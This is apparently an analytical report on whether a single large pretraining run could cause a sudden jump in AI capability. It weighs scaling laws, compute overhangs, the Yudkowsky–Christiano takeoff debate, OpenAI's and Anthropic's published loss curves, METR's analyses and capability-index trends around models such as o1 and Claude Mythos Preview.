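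Several modest gains can combine into a large one. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* cites a 2025 study in which newer methods of adjusting parameters matched a standard method with 1.3 to 1.4 times less compute. Five independent improvements of 1.4 times each would together be equivalent to 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, times the compute. A run ten times as large would then have about 54 times the effective compute. In the earlier example, this would lower the reducible loss from 0.081 to 0.040, while the larger run alone would lower it to 0.054.

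Real improvements often overlap, though, and two methods that remove the same inefficiency don't help twice as much as one. Laboratories also have a strong incentive to use improvements as they find them, because they can try them in a smaller model and sell it within months. This happened repeatedly in 2024. Understanding AI notes that, according to their developers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the larger Claude 3 Opus on a number of tests, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the smallest of its generation, beat the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro on key ones. By the time a record-size training run includes such improvements, customers may already have had most of the benefit.

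A larger version of the argument counts everything that AI companies could draw on as the unused resource. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, vast amounts of text were in digital form, and most office work took place on computers. AI companies could expand quickly because these resources already existed. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. By the second quarter of 2026, however, demand for computing was already growing faster than supply, and the article predicts that the reserve will run down over the next few years, in which case a future jump could not draw on it again.

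### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps researchers build better AI, each system could speed up the development of the next. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model of this process. In his model, early coding assistants speed up research a little, later systems speed it up more, and eventually AI does most of the research. Progress can become very fast overall without any single step being large.

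Suppose AI capability takes 12 months to double, then six months, then three. The three doublings take 21 months instead of the 36 they would have taken at the original pace, so the latest model arrives 15 months early. If the pattern continued forever, all later doublings together would take no more than another three months. That can't happen in practice, but it shows how capability can get far ahead of an old trend without a jump. In the terms used earlier, this is a trend break and not a one-off step. A company that knew only the old trend might still see the latest model as a jump.

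The work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster research can go. If AI did 80% of the research ten times as fast and people did the other 20% at the usual pace, the whole project would take 28% of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Experiments also need chips, which are scarce, and a large training run takes weeks or months however quickly someone designs it. Laboratories have begun to measure the actual speed-up. A gradual effect of this kind would normally show up in several releases before it produced one far ahead of trend.

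It could, however, widen the gap between laboratories. Second Thoughts notes that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's engineers could use Claude Mythos for their own work while most customers could not. If an unreleased model is a much better research assistant than anything on sale, its owner can do research faster than rivals who lack access to it.

### Pretraining or any method

Only some of these arguments are specific to pretraining. Lumpy compute matters most for large pretraining runs because they need so many chips, and unused improvements tend to build up between these runs because they are rare. Reinforcement learning may come to share both features. According to Transformer, its cost was already becoming comparable to pretraining's by late 2025.

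The threshold argument applies to any method that makes models more reliable. The argument about AI research does too, because better research tools could improve every stage of training. A jump that came mainly through either route would support the claim's first premise but not its second.

The supply of text also limits pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens in the world, when leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion. Training data could therefore grow about twentyfold. If parameters grew by the same factor, compute could grow about 400-fold before the text ran out, not counting repeated or machine-written text. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell rapidly in 2026, so Caputo's view in early 2025 that pretraining might already be reaching its limits looks premature.

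### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers known for their work on the risks of advanced AI, debated in writing in September 2021 whether progress would be sudden or gradual. They were considering much larger changes than new prices and contracts. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He still thought there was about a one-in-three chance of a fast transition. Either view allows for a jump of a year or two, but their disagreements also bear on whether one is likely.

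Christiano starts from the premise that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks little follows from this, because the worse one might come only a month or even an hour earlier. Shortly before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of material almost sustained one, but it was not yet useful.

Christiano also holds that the slightly worse AI would have nearly as much effect on the world. Yudkowsky's main counterexample is chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to ours but who have had far less than a tenth of our impact. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies are trying to make useful products, which people usually improve step by step. Yudkowsky still thinks the example proves that a small change in design can bring a wide range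 of new abilities, whatever the process was selecting for.

Christiano argues on economic grounds that if a company could earn a fortune from a training run, someone could probably have earned a good deal six months earlier by spending half as much. With many competitors looking for profitable gains, one of them is likely to take that earlier opportunity, so a weaker version usually comes first. Buyers then have time to adjust before the stronger version arrives.

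The scaling law supports this argument for pretraining. In the earlier example, halving the compute raises the reducible loss by about 13%, but the total loss only from 1.898 to 1.909. A rival with half the compute and equally good methods would get a slightly worse model, unless the difference crossed an important threshold.

Yudkowsky answered with cases in which one laboratory had moved far ahead of everyone else, such as AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano thought that AlphaGo was ahead by a few years at most, and that it came when a large laboratory took over a problem from individual programmers. He expected such leaps to become rarer once companies were spending heavily, because someone would already have found the easy gains. He accepted that a sudden increase in spending would weaken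 his case, for example if investment in AI research went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. A large enough jump in compute could therefore weaken it too.

They also disagreed about whether a weaker version would earn much. Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow-moving organisations often block modest improvements, so a technology might make little money until it was good enough to get around them. In that case, steadily improving models could still produce a sudden change in spending.

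Christiano expected AI systems that were mediocre at improving AI to come before systems that were excellent at it. Yudkowsky compared AI improving AI to a chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and grows if it produces 1.001. Christiano replied that AI would be contributing about as much as human researchers when it overtook them, so progress at that point would be faster but not yet explosive.

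Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find predictions on which they clearly differed. They considered Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had introduced that summer. Christiano guessed that its value might start below $10 million a year and then double annually, with the size of each step depending on when companies chose to release new versions. Yudkowsky expected a less regular path and would not have been very surprised by either stagnation or a massive leap. Five doublings from $10 million would give $320 million, which now looks much too low for coding tools in general. By the second quarter of 2026, Second Thoughts described coding agents as an enormous source of income. But that income grew over a series of competing products, which fits Christiano's economic argument.

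His argument is weaker when applied to today's market because there are so few competitors. Second Thoughts counted only five companies that had been able to spend the billions of dollars needed to develop a leading model, and judged that just two, OpenAI and Anthropic, were setting the pace. With so few, quite possibly nobody will do the intermediate run, perhaps because one company is short of chips and another is concentrating on reinforcement learning. A laboratory could also keep the intermediate model off general sale, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so that most buyers would miss that step.

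## What the laboratories' training-loss records show

Leading laboratories rarely publish their models' loss, so for years outsiders could only guess how much pretraining was improving. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that modern AI's intelligence comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that other methods harness it. He wanted laboratories to share a measure of progress in prediction, and accepted that competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stood.

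The record covers 13 base models (those that have finished pretraining but not the later stages), from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI scored them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training text. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI did this because large models are often trained on the questions in public tests, so a better score may only mean that a model has memorized more of them.

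OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity, which, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), is the same average error under another name. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 20%, its log-perplexity on them would be

(0.693 + 0.916 + 1.609) ÷ 3 = 1.073.

The figures below come from OpenAI's post, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column shows the probability the model typically gave the right token, calculated from each loss.

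| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These losses are far below the 1.9 in the earlier scaling-law example, largely because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. They can be meaningfully compared only with other losses in OpenAI's own series.

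### How sharp the break is

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fits two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out the internal model. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The range is wide because there are only 13 models, and a handful of them determine the slope of the second line.

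By mid-November, nine months after the break, the steeper line had fallen by 0.117, while the old trend would have fallen by about 0.017. The formula used earlier for discontinuities converts the extra 0.1 into more than four and a half years of progress at the old rate.

That gap opened over several models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 was roughly level with GPT-4.5, the large model OpenAI released in early 2025, so it improved little on the previous best. GPT-6.2 was far ahead of both, and the internal model was further ahead still. Improvement across several models over most of a year looks more like a trend break than a one-off step, but with so few data points, a series of unusually large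 steps would look much the same.

An acceleration needs explaining because, under the scaling laws described earlier, the yearly fall in loss should shrink if compute grows by a constant factor every year. Weng reviews these laws in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026).

The explanation also matters for planning, because reducing the loss from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take about five or six months at the new pace but around three years at the old one.

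### Whether the measurement is at fault

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. Suppose the old tokenizer split a sample of code into 1,000 tokens and a model had an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer split the same code into 950 longer tokens and the model predicted the code equally well, the total would still be 900, but the average would rise to 0.947, making the model look worse.

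If that happened here, GPT-4o was a bigger advance over GPT-4 than the chart suggests, and there was more progress during the flat years than it shows. This would lower METR's ratio. But the change of tokenizer could not have produced the fall in 2026, because it came two years earlier. Only a second change with the opposite effect could have done that, and nobody has pointed to one.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI concedes that its sample of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz doubts, with good reason, that the small sample accounts for the break. Every model had to predict the same code, so an unusually easy sample would have helped the old models as well as the new ones.

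OpenAI's models may also have improved more at code than at everything else, which is harder to rule out. Raschka suspects that some of the gains in pretraining come from unglamorous decisions such as how much code to put in the training text. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, the loss on code would have fallen quickly, while prediction of medical or legal text might have improved much less. The gain would be real, but narrower than it appears on the chart. A second loss curve for ordinary prose would help settle this.

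### Two lost years and a catch-up

The simplest explanation comes from gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, who argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information already accounts for most of the break in METR's line. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, almost exactly when the line bends, it had a new model known as Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

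On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research, and then used the computing capacity it had built up meanwhile for a few increasingly large runs. The timing fits, because gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2, and outsiders estimate that a very large run takes three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be better than this one, and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

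A rough calculation supports gw. Take the exponent of 0.178 from the Chinchilla law and a starting loss of 0.90. We can then work out how fast OpenAI's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) would have to grow to produce each of METR's two slopes:

yearly growth = ((0.90 − L₀) ÷ (0.90 − yearly fall − L₀))^(1 ÷ 0.178)

The answer depends on L₀, the loss that no amount of compute could remove. Nobody knows its value for OpenAI's code, so the table uses three assumed values.

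| Assumed floor | Growth needed for a fall of 0.022 a year | Growth needed for a fall of 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 16 times |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 62 times |

The first column of results is surprisingly low. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or more than fourfold a year, and methods were improving as well. A laboratory that put a normal share of this growth into better base models should have improved them by much more than 1.5 times a year. OpenAI was instead putting much of its effort into reasoning.

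Growth of 16 times in a year is fast, but a laboratory with a backlog of improvements could achieve it. In the earlier example, a tenfold larger run and five saved-up improvements gave 54 times the effective compute. The Chinchilla exponent comes from smaller models trained on general text, so none of these figures is an estimate of what OpenAI did. But they show that a ratio of seven can result as much from slow early progress as from fast later progress.

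The longer record supports the same conclusion. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.76 or lower, an average of at least 0.04 a year. That is about twice METR's slope for the early years and a quarter of its slope for 2026. If OpenAI had used each improvement as soon as it was available, its loss might have fallen steadily at roughly that average rate, with no break to report.

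If the catch-up explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If the next few models keep lowering it by 0.156 a year through 2027, something else must be driving the decline.

### More compute or better methods

Even if OpenAI was catching up, the record doesn't show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better training methods. The claim that a large training run could reset the market depends on larger runs having contributed a good deal. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If all the models then lay on one smooth curve, compute would explain the fall, but if the 2026 models lay well below the earlier models' curve, OpenAI must have found better methods or data.

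An improvement may come from both a new method and a larger training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a change in model design gives a 1.1-fold gain in efficiency at 10²⁰ operations and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. A laboratory that adopts such a method needs the large run to get most of the benefit, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between the two.

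Anthropic has been more open about compute. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He adds that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, and that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the growth in capabilities in recent years.

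This is strong evidence against a simple version of the claim, that whoever finishes the largest run makes the jump in capability. A run of 10²⁶ operations is a tenth the size of the 10²⁷ run that Josh You discussed, and about four times the size of the invented model in the opening example. Anthropic reached the front with runs in that range. However, "most" allows for one or two much larger models, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

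METR has also examined why Anthropic's progress sped up. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since that month. METR thought that AI assistance probably drove much of the change but found no decisive evidence for this. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) quotes METR as confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

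Pachocki expects methods to matter more in future. AI systems have recently produced a run of new results in mathematics, and he thinks something similar could conceivably happen in pretraining as soon as 2027. If many new methods appeared, they would benefit every laboratory that found or copied them, including those without the largest data centres.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan replied to Pachocki in an article published on 4 December, which included Anthropic's loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the latest internal models and includes Claude Mythos Preview. Each company measures loss on its own data, so a lower loss at one company does not mean its model is better. It is safest to compare how fast each company's loss has fallen recently with how fast it fell before.

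METR updated its analysis after the curve came out. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's training loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less marked than OpenAI's. METR suggests this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the earlier years, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

This roughly fits gw's explanation. A company that never stalled has no catching up to do, so its curve should bend less. But its curve apparently still bent somewhat, and a stall at OpenAI can't explain that. Growing computing capacity or help from AI in research could have affected both companies, in addition to any catching up at OpenAI.

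### Equal loss, unequal capability

Loss would matter less to the claim if it were a poor guide to what finished models can do. Kaplan compares loss with capability directly, using OpenAI's published losses and AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) sets out the figures, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3.

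| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are OpenAI's early reasoning models. They scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, because the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

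GPT-4.5 is the closest test of the claim in the table, because it was OpenAI's attempt at a much larger pretraining run. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, or about 15 months of progress at METR's early rate, and it scored ten points higher, a real improvement. But o3, released within months, scored another 12 points higher even though its base model had a clearly worse loss. So in early 2025, the size of the pretraining run did not predict which of the two models would score higher.

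The comparison may understate the value of pretraining, because GPT-4.5 did not get the training in reasoning that o3 did, and a better base model may well gain more from such training. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training gives it access to that knowledge. The table shows that a laboratory can fall behind even with a better base model, and that a rival may be able to compete with a large pretraining run without doing one of its own, but it doesn't prove that a large run is worth little.

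The first of three drawbacks Kaplan lists is that reinforcement learning doesn't show up in the loss. The second is that laboratories can shift the loss by changing how they train a model or how they format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be highly capable, yet its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to a token that does occur. The third drawback concerns Pachocki's proposal that laboratories set common limits on loss. Kaplan thinks such limits would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

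Larsen and colleagues also object that laboratories under a limit would go on discovering better methods without using them, and could catch up very quickly if the limit ended. A regulator's deliberate policy would then have produced the kind of jump that gw thinks OpenAI caused by accident.

### No matching break in capability

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has a break at the time that would correspond to pretraining improving seven times as fast from February 2026, although such a change might be expected to make finished models improve faster too. METR discussed this in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) set out METR's index in November.

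METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that can reason usefully for 50,000 tokens will solve problems that a model that can do so for only 5,000 cannot, even if both predict text equally well. Most tests in the indices let models write as much as they need, so both kinds of improvement raise scores. Suppose an index rose by 15 points a year, with 13 points coming from better use of tokens and two from better prediction. If the split later became three and 12, the loss curve would bend sharply, but the index would still rise by 15 points a year.

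The note presents this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its main reports. The obvious weakness is that the two effects must offset each other closely. That may be less of a coincidence than it sounds, because a laboratory has a limited number of researchers and chips, and those it assigns to reasoning are unavailable for pretraining.

The history of the indices gives the idea some support. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's capability scores began rising roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Its loss was flat at the time. When the loss later began to fall faster, capability progress did not speed up.

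WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems, gives models little room to make up for a weak base model, because they have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Of the four measures Epoch AI examined, it was the only one on which progress did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived. If METR's explanation is right, progress on restricted tests like this one should have sped up in 2026 along with the fall in training loss.

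An average over many tests can also hide a sudden gain in one field. OpenAI says that its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. This would fit the loss thresholds that Du (2024) found in much smaller models. A pharmaceutical company or a bank that needed such an ability might see a jump that no index recorded. Nobody seems to have known in advance where the threshold was. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that not one person on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

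The records therefore make a jump from pretraining more plausible than it looked in 2025, when many people thought the method was nearing its limits. The most likely source appears to be a laboratory that has neglected pretraining while accumulating computing capacity and unused methods. But OpenAI was in that position in early 2026, and its rapid gains in prediction were spread over a series of models, while overall capability kept improving at about the same pace. A single large training run would have to raise capability more than those gains did to reset how buyers pay for AI.

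## What tests of finished models show

OpenAI's faster progress in prediction matters to a buyer only if the finished models can do more as a result. To find out, laboratories and outside groups give models large sets of problems, usually called benchmarks, and follow the scores over time. A single benchmark is a poor guide to jumps in capability because scores stay near zero while models are too weak for it, then climb steeply, and level off when few unsolved problems are left. Capability indices combine many benchmarks to avoid this problem.

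### How a capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method that examiners developed for comparing people who had sat different exams. Each test item has a difficulty and each model has an ability. The chance that the model solves the item is

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how quickly the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3. Software fits the abilities, difficulties and discriminations to match the known results as closely as possible. In the ECI, each item is a whole benchmark, and the formula gives the share of its problems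 that a model is expected to solve.

An invented example shows why this helps. Four models with evenly spaced abilities take an easy test (b = 0) and a hard one (b = 5), both with a discrimination of 1.

| Ability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 88% | 5% |
| 4 | 98% | 27% |
| 6 | Over 99% | 73% |

The hard test alone shows very little progress and then a leap from 27% to 73%, while the easy test alone suggests that progress stopped. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a benchmark cannot distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one when both score 0%. Combining the two tests shows that progress came in even steps.

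The abilities have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The scores are estimates with wide margins. For example, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. dprkay also worries that index scores may tend to follow straight lines however capability changes, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and laboratories train models with the benchmarks in mind. If so, an index would hide some real jumps.

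### The break in 2024

The best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year until reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Since then it has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, which used scores collected on 1 September 2026.

In its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons on a log scale, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML. Three of the curves used straight lines, either a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, or a line that could bend once. The other five steepened continuously, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated both steps.

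On every measure except WeirdML, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and climbed two to three times as fast. Several continuously steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate of growth. It also warned that the three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because software can check the answers.

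So the 2024 change was both a one-off jump and a break in the trend. In Epoch AI's September data, the trend line for reasoning models begins at 137.3 points on 12 September 2024, when the line for other models was at 132.6. That 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the other models' rate. OpenAI's o1, released that December, was 8.4 points above the line for other models, or about 16 months ahead of it.

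A larger pretraining run did not cause the clearest capability jump in the public record. OpenAI's o1 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. Over the same few months, laboratories began using much more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and used more computing power for each answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes, but none of them requires a bigger base model.

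GPT-4.5, the product of a much larger pretraining run, scored 137.6 in February 2025. That was 2.1 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models, or about four months ahead of it. This slightly understates its lead, because Epoch AI included GPT-4.5 when fitting the line. But the trend line for reasoning models had by then reached 143.8, so a buyer who wanted the best general performance had no reason to choose GPT-4.5.

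Since the break, no model has been far from the new trend line. The table compares some of the record-holders with Epoch AI's trend on the day each was released. It also includes one model from late 2025 that only just beat the previous record.

| Model | Release | Score | Trend on that day | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | 6 weeks ahead |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | 5 weeks ahead |
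| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | On trend |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | 8 weeks behind |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 6 weeks ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 2 weeks ahead |

These distances are all smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which is 3 points either way, or about 11 weeks. They are also measured from a line that Epoch AI fitted to the same models afterwards, which makes the models look closer to the trend than they would have looked in advance. Epoch AI's range for the next record-holder allows for this. In June 2026 the range extended about 5 points above the line, so a model would have had to be more than four months ahead of the line to stand out clearly.

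### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is missing from that table because Epoch AI's public list does not include it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a striking leap over Claude Opus 4.6 in many benchmark scores, larger than most earlier releases had brought. Early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use a model widely.

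On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview scored roughly 8 points more than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anthropic's models had previously been gaining about 15.5 points a year. At that rate, two months would have brought 2.6 points, so the new model was 5.4 points, or about four months, ahead of the company's trend. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the gain at more than eight months of progress, which is what 8 points would represent at an earlier trend of just under 12 points a year.

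Anthropic also compared the slope of its scores before and after a breakpoint. The later slope was 1.86 times the earlier one with one choice of breakpoint and 4.28 times with another. A range this wide is normal when the last model in a series is unusual. A gain of 8 points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year, about three times the old rate. If the later slope is measured from five months earlier, and those months were on trend, the same model's gain is averaged with their slower progress and the rate falls to about 25 points a year, or 1.6 times the old rate.

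The most dramatic figure outside the index comes from Anthropic's test of how much each new model can speed up some training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is roughly four doublings in 11 months. Without the results for the models in between, it is unclear whether this was a jump or a steady climb.

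The release dates may exaggerate how quickly capability rose from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, less than three weeks after Opus 4.6 went on sale. But Opus 4.6 must also have existed for some time before its release, so nobody outside the company can say how much time separated the two models.

### Four explanations for the jump

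*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Opus. This explanation would help the claim most, because it attributes the jump to scale. The post guesses that training took about 10²⁷ operations, but notes that the long-run trend in training compute would predict roughly that amount, unless Anthropic's own models had been on a lower trend. Kaplan later said that outsiders usually overestimate Anthropic's compute, which suggests that the guess is too high.

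dprkay finds it hard to square a jump from scale with METR's confidence that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. One way out is that Mythos Preview used about as much compute as the trend implied, while the smaller Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which came out just after it, used much less. In that case Mythos Preview would look exceptional mainly beside Anthropic's cheaper models.

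Some of the gain was also Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the public ECI in February 2026, about eight weeks behind the trend for the best models from any laboratory. If Mythos Preview's 8-point gain on Anthropic's index carries over to the public one, it would have scored about 163. The industry trend for 7 April was 159.5, so the model would have been about three months ahead of it, compared with four months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. Its score would also have been within Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-holder, which was about 156.7 to 164.2. Sixteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. This conversion is rough because the two indices use different tests, but the error would have to be large for Mythos Preview to be a clear break from the industry trend.

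AECI includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the company may train its models with those tests in mind. If so, a model could gain more on AECI than on tests the company doesn't control. The concern is reasonable, but the same practice would have raised the scores of earlier Claude models too, so it explains a jump only if Anthropic began doing it more.

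Finally, this was one score, and Epoch AI's intervals for the strongest models extend about 3 points in each direction. An 8-point difference between two models is probably real, but chance could account for a good part of the roughly 3.5-point excess over the industry trend.

Anthropic believed that the gains were above its previous trend and that it could attribute them to factors other than AI speeding up research. It did not name those factors publicly, and it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Overall, the evidence supports a real but moderate jump in general capability, of perhaps three or four months. The advance in cybersecurity was bigger. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which was the main reason Anthropic restricted access to it.

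### Whether later models fell back to trend

The scores of later models help to show whether Mythos Preview was a fluke, a one-off step or the start of a trend break.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone can support a case for a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models METR saw in the autumn rule this out because they are too far above the trend line. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well. The ratio is 1.69 if the faster pace starts ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from using it.

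The smaller Opus models also caught up. Leaving out the Mythos models, dprkay finds that the recent Opus line rises 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. At those rates the lines would soon cross, so one of the slopes has to change. A likely reason Opus is rising faster is that Anthropic can use a large model's output to train a smaller one. Claude Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos line, so within months a cheaper product could do much of what the large model could.

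Scores across the whole industry show much less of a jump. Claude Fable 5 set the ECI record on 9 June, scoring only 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro. No model released by mid-August beat it, and by then the record had fallen about seven weeks behind the industry's trend, even though Anthropic was still above its own earlier trend.

Epoch AI's data end before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November. Extending its trend line gives an expected score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of about 165 to 174 for a new record-holder. Only a score above 174 would be clear evidence of a jump. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first and Astra second on its own index on 17 November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), but a ranking can't show how far either model is from the trend. dprkay thinks some versions of that index gave plainly silly scores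 to new models, including GPT-6 Astra. The lack of a matching bend in Epoch's ECI or METR's own index, which METR discussed in December, is better evidence that the newest models did not make a large jump.

### One acceleration or two

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of whether a leading laboratory has sped up. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks there. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

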